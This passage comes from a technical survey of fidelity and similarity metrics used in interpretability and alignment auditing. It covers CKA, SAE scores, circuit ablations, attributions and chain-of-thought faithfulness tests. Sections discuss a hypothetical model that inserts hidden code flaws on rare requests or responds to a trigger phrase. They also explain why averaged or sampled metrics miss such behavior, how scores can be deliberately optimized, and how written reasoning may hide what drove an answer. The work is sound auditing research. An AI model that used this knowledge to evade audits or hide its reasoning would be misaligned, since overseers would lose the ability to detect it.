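| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Smaller drop is better | None needed |

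ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree mainly because an explanation does not specify exactly what it claims. In their view, researchers share the general idea that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behavior, but this idea leaves open which claim should be accurate. They consider this a bigger cause than rival ideas of faithfulness or different errors in measuring the same quantity. The list "both bureau reports" could mean that the refusal depended on those two features, which is largely true, or that they fully account for it, which is false because they produce a probability of 0.7, not 0.9. More precise measurement would not show which meaning is right, because that depends on what people use the explanation for.

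This reasoning is convincing for the tests in the table, but the framework partly guarantees the argument's conclusion. The framework includes only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs, so they all share a standard of accuracy from the start. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation has a different idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

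### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues examine adverse action notices to show how a setting can narrow the choice. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but prescribes no method for selecting them.

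In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It switches factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, records how much each switch changes the model's score, and averages over every possible order. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages. In the example that Shanklin and colleagues use, a higher score makes refusal more likely, and two factors matter only in combination:

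| Factor | Effect on the score | Share under the bank's procedure | Drop if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4, only with high utilization | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization (share of available credit in use) | 4, only with short history | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first two factors get 2 each because whichever switches later causes the whole change of 4, and each switches later in half of the orders. A notice that gives two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If a credit bureau had misreported the utilization, an applicant who relied on this notice could easily miss the error.

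That is a weakness of the procedure, because the notices are partly meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. In the example with two bureau reports, correcting only one has no effect, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how lenders should treat such combinations.

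They find it clearer which applicant to use as the reference. A refused applicant needs to know where the application fell short of approval, so the reference should be someone near the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor.

The case also shows that a perfect score can mean little. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the bank's procedure always selects the notice with the highest score on one version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure is optimal by that test because both make the same disputed assumption about how to divide up joint effects.

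### Interventions the model was trained to handle

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a definition that deals directly with unfamiliar inputs. They work at the company Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a language model designed for interpretability. On their definition, an attribution is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the attribution predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$:

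$$|\Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit of an output token and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the predicted change. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce.

Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with masked tokens resemble its training data. Researchers can therefore mask a word and measure the effect without retraining the model, as ROAR requires, so they test the same network that the attribution explains. In one of the model's layers, the contributions of named concepts and an unexplained remainder add up exactly to each output logit, so researchers can use a concept's contribution to calculate exactly how editing that concept changes the logit.

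The definition still requires someone to choose the interventions. Suppose the bank in the loan example had trained its model on applications with missing fields, so that removing a feature was valid. The attributions that give both bureau reports 0 would still satisfy agreement perfectly when features are removed one at a time, but would fail when two are removed together. Validity avoids inputs the model was not trained to handle, but it does not determine which comparisons matter for a given use, which is the problem Shanklin and colleagues describe. The two proposals are compatible, since developers could first choose the interventions that matter and then train the model to handle them.

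Exact agreement also doesn't guarantee that a concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output. They therefore treat label accuracy as a separate requirement. Their approach also requires control over training, so it offers no guarantee for models already trained in the usual way.

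### Scores for written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one this text describes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They argued that if the answer never changes, the model did not need the reasoning. By this measure, reasoning became more faithful as models grew to 13 billion parameters and less faithful beyond that.

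Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three other families of models and found a flaw. Some small models prefer a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, so they give the same answer twice for a reason unrelated to reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and divided by the share of questions on which the model still chose the same letter:

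$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}.$$

A model that always answers A and a model that always knows the right answer each give the same answer with and without reasoning, so both have a raw unfaithfulness of 100%. Shuffling the options never changes the first model's letter, so its normalized score is 1/1, or 1. With four options, the right answer keeps its letter after a quarter of shuffles, so the second model's score is 1/0.25, or 4.

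The correction removes the letter bias, but accuracy then explains 74% of the variation in the normalized score across models and benchmarks, compared with 2.5% for the raw score. Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, and advise against using changed answers to measure faithfulness. A model that could have answered without reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes.

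Another common test gives the model a hint toward a wrong answer and checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, then had three automatic classifiers judge the same texts. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases without such phrases raised the figure to 82.6%, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. The gap depended on the type of hint:

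| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggested answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Information in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, but Sonnet was instructed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that a professor suggested B and that its own analysis also leads to B, the phrase search counts this as faithful and Sonnet does not. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's stricter reading is more useful for finding hidden influences, because every model in this dataset had changed its answer after seeing the hint, which makes a claim of independent analysis doubtful.

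The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with, and all three classifiers read only the text, so none could check what the model had relied on.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to improve one score and checked whether other scores also improved, to test whether the scores measure the same thing. Four of the scores each rely on a different change to the written reasoning: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Training on one of these four improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions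 and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If training affected the other scores only randomly, about 36 of 72 would improve.

Some conflict among these scores is unsurprising. A model's answer should change when researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, but not when they paraphrase the reasoning. A model that ignored its reasoning entirely would therefore get a perfect score on the paraphrase test and fail the mistake test.

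Sun and colleagues got more consistent results from a score based on changing the model instead of the text. They made the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time and counted how often its answer changed. Training for this score improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases. It was therefore a better training target in these experiments, which used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. However, agreement with other scores does not prove that this score measures faithfulness.

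*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides a more direct check by comparing two models, one of which the researchers had independent reason to expect to be more faithful. Every score they tried showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but not all ranked them in the expected order. One score measured how much a model's predictions shift, by KL divergence, when its reasoning is removed. The shift should be larger for the model that depends more on its reasoning, but it was smaller. In a separate experiment on repairing computer code, a related KL score varied strongly with the model's uncertainty about its answer. The paper therefore uses gradient-based scores, which ranked the two models as expected, as its main measures.

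## Which properties a fidelity metric needs for alignment work

For each of the nine cases, the table lists what affects the score too little, what affects it too much, the score's baseline, and the main fix researchers have proposed.

| Case | Too little effect on the score | Too much effect on the score | Baseline | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA after a few inputs move | The inputs that stay in place | Distant inputs | None | Partial: use the order of distances, or leave out outliers |
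| CKA with small components missing | Low-variance directions | The largest directions | None | Partial: Procrustes, or readouts for chosen tasks |
| Convergence of large networks | Exact distances, in neighbor scores | Width, depth and sample size | Often none | Shuffling or debiasing, for the chance level |
| Stitching | Which features the sender uses | How tightly the classes cluster | The receiver alone | Partial: direct matching, or inputs the sender cannot tell apart |
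| Choice of inputs | Inputs left out | Which categories researchers include | Untrained networks | None, except repeating the comparison on other inputs |
| Loss recovered | Differences between good SAEs | Damage from the ablation | Layer set to zero | Publish all three losses |
| Circuit scores | Errors that cancel in the average | Ablation method, denominators near zero | Often a corrupted prompt | Partial: bounded scores and a stated ablation |
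| Descriptions of SAE latents | Descriptions that are too broad | Patterns in the text itself | Guessing | Partial: random SAEs as a baseline, or scores such as IoU |
| Explanations of single outputs | Joint effects of features | Unfamiliar altered inputs | The original input | Partial: choose the changes by use, and train the model for them |

### Faults that more data would remove

We can sort these faults by whether they would remain if each score were computed on unlimited inputs of the same kind. CKA's chance level would fall to zero. Two unrelated layers of 1,024 units score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, but about 0.001 on a million. This error comes from having a small sample, so shuffling and debiasing can correct for it without more data.

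More data would not help CKA detect a missing low-variance direction, because CKA gives such directions little weight however many inputs are used. Calibrating CKA against shuffled inputs doesn't fix this, for the same reason. More prompts would not settle whether a circuit test should replace activations with zeros or averages, and more recordings would not show which vowels to include in a comparison.

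When loss recovered scores crowd together near 100%, evaluating on more text would not spread them out, but publishing the three underlying losses solves the problem.

### Ten candidate properties

The cases suggest ten properties, each with a simple test:

| Property | Test | Score that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A known chance level | Shuffle one network's inputs | CKA on wide layers |
| Resolution near the top | Double the error and see how far the score moves | Loss recovered |
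| Indifference to changes the model ignores | Move activations in directions that later layers don't use | CKA |
| Sensitivity to changes in behavior that matters | Delete information that a task needs | CKA |
| Separation of trained from random systems | Randomize the weights | Scores for descriptions of latents |
| Validity under intervention | Change what replaces the ablated parts | Circuit scores |
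| Attention to rare failures | Plant an error on one input in 10,000 | Any plain average |
| Resistance to deliberate optimization | Optimize the score and check what else improves | CKA and linear regression |
| Declared inputs and baselines | Ask another team to reproduce the score from the description | Vowel comparisons that report only how many vowels they used |
| The triangle inequality, for clustering | Check every group of three networks | One minus CKA |

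Some of these properties are minimum requirements, such as separating trained from random systems. A score that can't do this is a poor guide to what training produced, but many weak scores can, because the difference between the systems is so large. The test can be too strict if it requires random systems to score zero, since latents in a random network can track real patterns in the text.

Indifference and sensitivity come from Ding and colleagues, who compared choosing a similarity score to choosing a statistical test. A test can miss a real effect or report one that isn't there. To measure both errors, they take a collection of representations and use as a reference the one that supports the most accurate classifier. They use the score to measure how far every other representation is from the reference, then correlate these distances with the differences in accuracy. They don't expect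 correlations near 1, because a score should reflect every important difference between representations, and accuracy on one task is only one of them.

### How researchers test similarity scores

Klabunde and colleagues extended this approach in ReSi, which applies six tests to 24 scores, using 14 kinds of network and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two tests ask whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The others use models that the researchers built to differ:

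- Some models learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- Some learn from data with a planted shortcut that reveals the label, and others from data where the shortcut is unreliable.
- Some learn from altered copies of the training examples, which makes them less sensitive to such alterations.
- Within a single model, layers that are far apart should be less similar than layers that are close together.

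No score did well everywhere. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was always in the top half. The best score for images was the little-used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neighbors that two representations share divided by the number that appear in either one.

The table shows three scores for BERT on movie reviews and a small ResNet on photographs. The values for accuracy, predictions and layer order are rank correlations. For the other tests, 1 means the score perfectly separated the groups of models.

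| Test | CKA, text | CKA, images | Procrustes, text | Procrustes, images | Jaccard, text | Jaccard, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Predictions | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered examples | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
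| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The results for accuracy are poor partly because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Individual predictions are a better target, but no score in the full set had a correlation with them above 0.56 for BERT or 0.45 for the ResNet.

The shortcut test is the closest to an alignment problem, because it checks whether two models rely on different features. All three scores were perfect on images, but none of the 24 did better than 0.64 on text. Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, and they acknowledge they couldn't fully control what the models learned. A poor result could therefore mean the models differed less than intended.

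Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested similarity scores against behavior. Using 19 vision models and 20 image datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' predictions and mistakes. They then measured how well each similarity score agreed with the behavioral comparisons about which models were alike. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA.

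This is the best evidence in favor of CKA and Procrustes, though it mostly concerns large differences. The 19 models included some with random weights, which behave very differently from trained ones. A score that mainly separated these two groups could still correlate well with behavior, as happened with the rankings in the vowel study. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences between models. They also measured the behavior of newly trained linear classifiers, which may not match what the models themselves do.

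Another way to test a metric is to check whether its scores separate families of models. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) grouped 35 vision models by architecture and by whether they had learned from labels. It measured separation with d-prime, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. Soft matching pairs up individual units and can split a unit among several partners.

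These two kinds of test can favor metrics with opposite properties. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the measures of behavior barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers (d-prime of at most 0.61), while soft matching separated them with a d-prime of 1.61. If architecture makes little difference to behavior, a score that separates architectures well is sensitive to something that matters little for most safety questions. Wu, Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on human intuition, and that models from different families may really have similar representations.

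### Why a warning requires some false alarms

If a score stays the same whenever a network's outputs on the tested inputs do, researchers can't use it to detect problems on other inputs. Wanting a score that stays the same whenever all of a network's outputs do seems reasonable, but researchers can only check outputs on the inputs they test.

To see why, suppose that two networks $M$ and $M'$ give the same outputs on every test input, but $M'$ does something dangerous when a prompt contains a particular phrase that is not in the test. If replacing a network with one that has the same test outputs never changes the score $s$, then

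$$s(M, M') = s(M, M),$$

which is the score for a perfect match.

A score that can detect the hidden difference in $M'$ must therefore respond to some changes that don't affect the tested outputs. For example, $M'$ might have a new direction in its activations that encodes whether the phrase is present, and the activations might vary slightly along this direction even on ordinary prompts. But a score that responds to new directions in general will also respond to harmless changes, such as the shifts that lower CKA without changing any output, so researchers who use it will have to investigate some false alarms.

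Researchers can avoid the contradiction by weakening the requirement. A score can safely ignore changes that provably preserve the output for every possible input, such as reordering a layer's units and adjusting the next layer's weights to match. The proof relies on the weights, so it doesn't depend on which inputs anyone tests.

By the same argument, a similarity score should follow behavior only up to a point. If a score always agreed with a comparison of outputs, researchers could compare the outputs and skip the activations. Bo and colleagues also note that two networks can compute the same thing in different ways, so they don't treat every disagreement between a score and behavior as a fault in the score.

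### One dangerous input in 10,000

Suppose a model writes sound code except on one request in 10,000, where it adds a hidden flaw. An auditor has two stand-ins for the model. Stand-in A matches every normal answer but leaves out the flaw. Stand-in B reproduces the flaw but gives a harmlessly different answer to one request in 100. Measured by the share of matching answers, A scores 99.99% and B scores about 99%, so A ranks higher even though it leaves out the only behavior the auditor is looking for.

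Testing at random may not even reveal that A is imperfect. The probability that $n$ random requests include none of the dangerous ones is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \approx e^{-n/10{,}000}.$$

If a model inserts a flaw in an average of 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance that a random test sample contains no flaws is 90% for 1,000 requests, 37% for 10,000 and 5% for 30,000. If the model answers a million requests a day, it will insert about 100 flaws a day.

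Testing is much more efficient if the auditor can guess where to look. Suppose the flaw appears only in requests for code that handles payments, which are one request in 1,000, and affects a tenth of those. Then a test of 100 such requests would have less than a 0.01% chance of missing it. A separate score for each sensitive category is therefore more useful than a more precise overall average, but only if someone has thought of the right category.

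A metric can also report a high percentile of the error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many random inputs are needed to put an upper limit on a circuit's 99th-percentile error. With 1,736 inputs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 99% probability. Putting an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability takes 31,236 inputs. Even the 99.9th percentile would miss the flaw in the example, because more than 99.9% of A's answers match perfectly.

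In three published circuits, this approach found worst cases that were far from the average. For the indirect-object circuit, the KL divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 in a million combinations of original and replacement prompts. The worst prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, possibly because parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file" that the circuit wrongly predicted. That failure may be due more to the ablation than to the circuit.

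A large error doesn't always matter. The third circuit completes a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17...", where the ending has to be later than 41. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its divergence from the model was high in those cases because the original prompts had late years, which allow few endings, and the replacement prompts had early years, which allow many.

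Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that a poor circuit can match the model on one input by luck, and that adding components that improve the circuit overall can make that match worse. They therefore consider an average over many inputs more informative about whether the circuit computes the same function as the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, warns that a circuit which explains average behavior may still miss a pathway that only unusual or adversarial prompts activate. A report on a circuit should therefore include both the average and examples of the worst cases, so that readers can check those cases for a pattern.

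### Validity under intervention

Many fidelity scores require researchers to alter a network, and a score can end up measuring how well an explanation copes with the alteration. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They started with published circuits for four language tasks and replaced some of the components in each with others, so that every variant had the same size. Then they compared two measurements:

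1. The fidelity score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts, with the rest of the network ablated.
2. The behavioral test was the share of answers to 100 new prompts on which the circuit agreed with the full model, including its mistakes. For the task with years, any correct ending counted.

With resampling ablation, the fidelity score ranked the circuit with worse behavior higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the share was 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method. On the task with years, switching the ablation from resampling to zeros raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher with zeros did about 26 percentage points worse on average.

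That comparison is slightly biased against replacing missing activity with zeros, because the behavioral test also used resampling. "Worse behavior" therefore means worse when the missing activity is replaced with activity from other prompts. When both measurements used resampling, the wrongly preferred circuits in the four tasks were only 1.2 to 4.0 points worse on average. Some disagreement between the measurements is also unavoidable, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

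To find the cause, Geng and colleagues then took 100 cases in which the wrong preference persisted and restored some of the intact model's signals. The preference reversed in 96 of them, so the altered surroundings clearly contributed in those cases. This complicates an argument in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look too good, because unusual activations should harm its performance much more often than help it. Even if ablation lowers every circuit's score, it can lower a better circuit's score below a worse one's.

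Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. Their method finds circuits $C$ that stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model $G$ throughout a region around chosen inputs:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input.}$$

Researchers connected a circuit and the model to the same input and used a verification program to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a region. A similar procedure covers every value that the rest of the network could take over a region of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a few sampled replacements. The researchers found that tiny changes could break circuits chosen by ordinary sampling.

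So far they have applied this only to image models, and the guarantee covers only inputs inside the region, which excludes a rare trigger that looks unlike all the chosen inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which offers a different guarantee of stability, likewise warns that its guarantees hold only for a stated threat model and dataset, and that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

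### Declared choices and deliberate optimization

Researchers can reproduce a score only if they know how it was computed, because small details can change the result substantially. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On one graph dataset, the distance's correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a similar problem in neuroscience, where seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data. Each team used a different workflow, and their results differed.

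Full disclosure, however, makes a score easier to exploit. A developer who knows the exact inputs and baseline can train a model to score well on them, much as Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce CKA maps of their choice. Even without intending to cheat, a team that trains 50 SAEs and releases the one with the best score has optimized for that score.

A partial solution is to publish the procedure and the rule for choosing inputs, but keep the actual inputs hidden until the models are final, as the Re-Align contest did. However, each published result reveals something about the hidden inputs, so evaluators have to keep replacing them.

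Hidden inputs can't help if a high score is easy to reach, as it was with CKA when artificial data was optimized to match brain recordings. The only protection against that kind of optimization is a second measurement that the optimizer did not target.

### The triangle inequality and clustering

An auditor with thousands of versions of a model can't examine each one. A natural shortcut is to group similar versions and examine one from each group. This works better if the score behaves like an ordinary distance. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, set out three requirements for such a distance $d$:

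- $d(X,Y) = 0$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are equivalent, for instance when one is a rotation of the other.
- $d(X,Y) = d(Y,X)$.
- $d(X,Z) \le d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z)$, the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality justifies the shortcut. If two versions are each within 0.1 of the one the auditor examined, they can't be more than 0.2 apart.

People often turn CKA into a distance by subtracting it from 1, but the result can violate the triangle inequality. Take two uncorrelated features and three networks. Network X has all its variance in the first feature, Y has 63% in the first and 37% in the second, and Z has 37% in the first and 63% in the second. CKA is 0.87 between X and Y, 0.87 between Y and Z, and 0.50 between X and Z. The distance from X to Z is therefore 0.50, although going through Y gives a total of only 0.26.

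Researchers can fix this by using the angle whose cosine is the score. The angles here are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, so the triangle inequality holds. Williams and colleagues proved that it also holds for the angles from a broad family of scores computed after finding the best rotation or reordering of the units.

They also counted violations in real data, using one minus the cosine after the best rotation. Of the 1,128 pairs among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 were part of at least one violation, as were 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. The angle and one minus the cosine also produced somewhat different clusters of brain regions. Violations are most likely when many networks are very similar, as versions of one model usually are.

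A distance can't be negative, and this requirement can conflict with correcting for bias. Suppose the actual distance between two systems is zero, but researchers have to estimate it from different samples of neurons. Unbiased estimates must average zero, so some of them must be negative unless all of them are exactly zero.

A distance can also obey the three rules without being useful. For example, the difference in width between two layers obeys them, if layers of equal width count as equivalent, but it doesn't show what either layer represents. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry of representations may be only loosely connected to how networks solve problems.

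### Repair, combine, specify or replace

Researchers have responded to these problems in four ways. Some try to repair the scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, Williams and colleagues restored the triangle inequality, and *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes scores that obey the triangle inequality and limit the influence of outliers. Each repair fixes the fault it was designed for, but none of the three weights directions by whether a dangerous behavior depends on them, because that information isn't in the activations alone.

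*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) combines several similarity scores. It builds a graph of the models for each score, in which more similar models have stronger links, then repeatedly adjusts each graph toward the average of the others. This preserves links that several scores support and weakens isolated ones. The combined graph separated families of models more sharply than any single score did.

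Combining scores helps when their errors differ. But some versions of RSA and CKA are mathematically equivalent, so agreement between them may be only one piece of evidence. Fading out links that only one score supports is also risky for an auditor, because that score may be the only one sensitive to the relevant difference.

A third group ties each score to a stated use. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled which similarity measure is best and that existing measures serve different objectives. According to You and colleagues, anyone who reports convergence should say which relations among inputs the score preserves. Even for the single purpose of tracking differences in predictions, Klabunde and colleagues suggest different scores for different kinds of data: Jaccard similarity for images, RSA for graphs, and distance correlation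 (a relative of CKA) for language. Madsen and colleagues include the intended use in their definition of faithfulness.

In practice, this means replacing a question such as "How similar are these models?" with a narrower one. An auditor might ask whether fine-tuning changed a linear classifier's accuracy by more than two percentage points, when the classifier uses layer 20 to predict whether each statement in a given set of 5,000 is true. The answer could be wrong, but it is clear what would make it wrong. It does not apply to other layers, statements or properties.

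The most radical response is to replace the scores with tests of what people can do with an explanation. For example, researchers can use a circuit that is supposed to explain a behavior to predict the model's answers to new prompts, or edit the circuit and check whether the behavior changes as predicted. Geng and colleagues come close to this position. They judge circuits by the circuits' answers to new prompts and call for rethinking how researchers find and evaluate circuits.

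Task-based tests are harder to misread than an abstract score, but they require the same choices. Geng and colleagues had to decide what should replace the missing parts of the network, which prompts to use, and which answers to count as a match. Task-based tests also cover only the tasks that someone thought to include, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what a model is hiding still needs some broad comparison to decide where to look.
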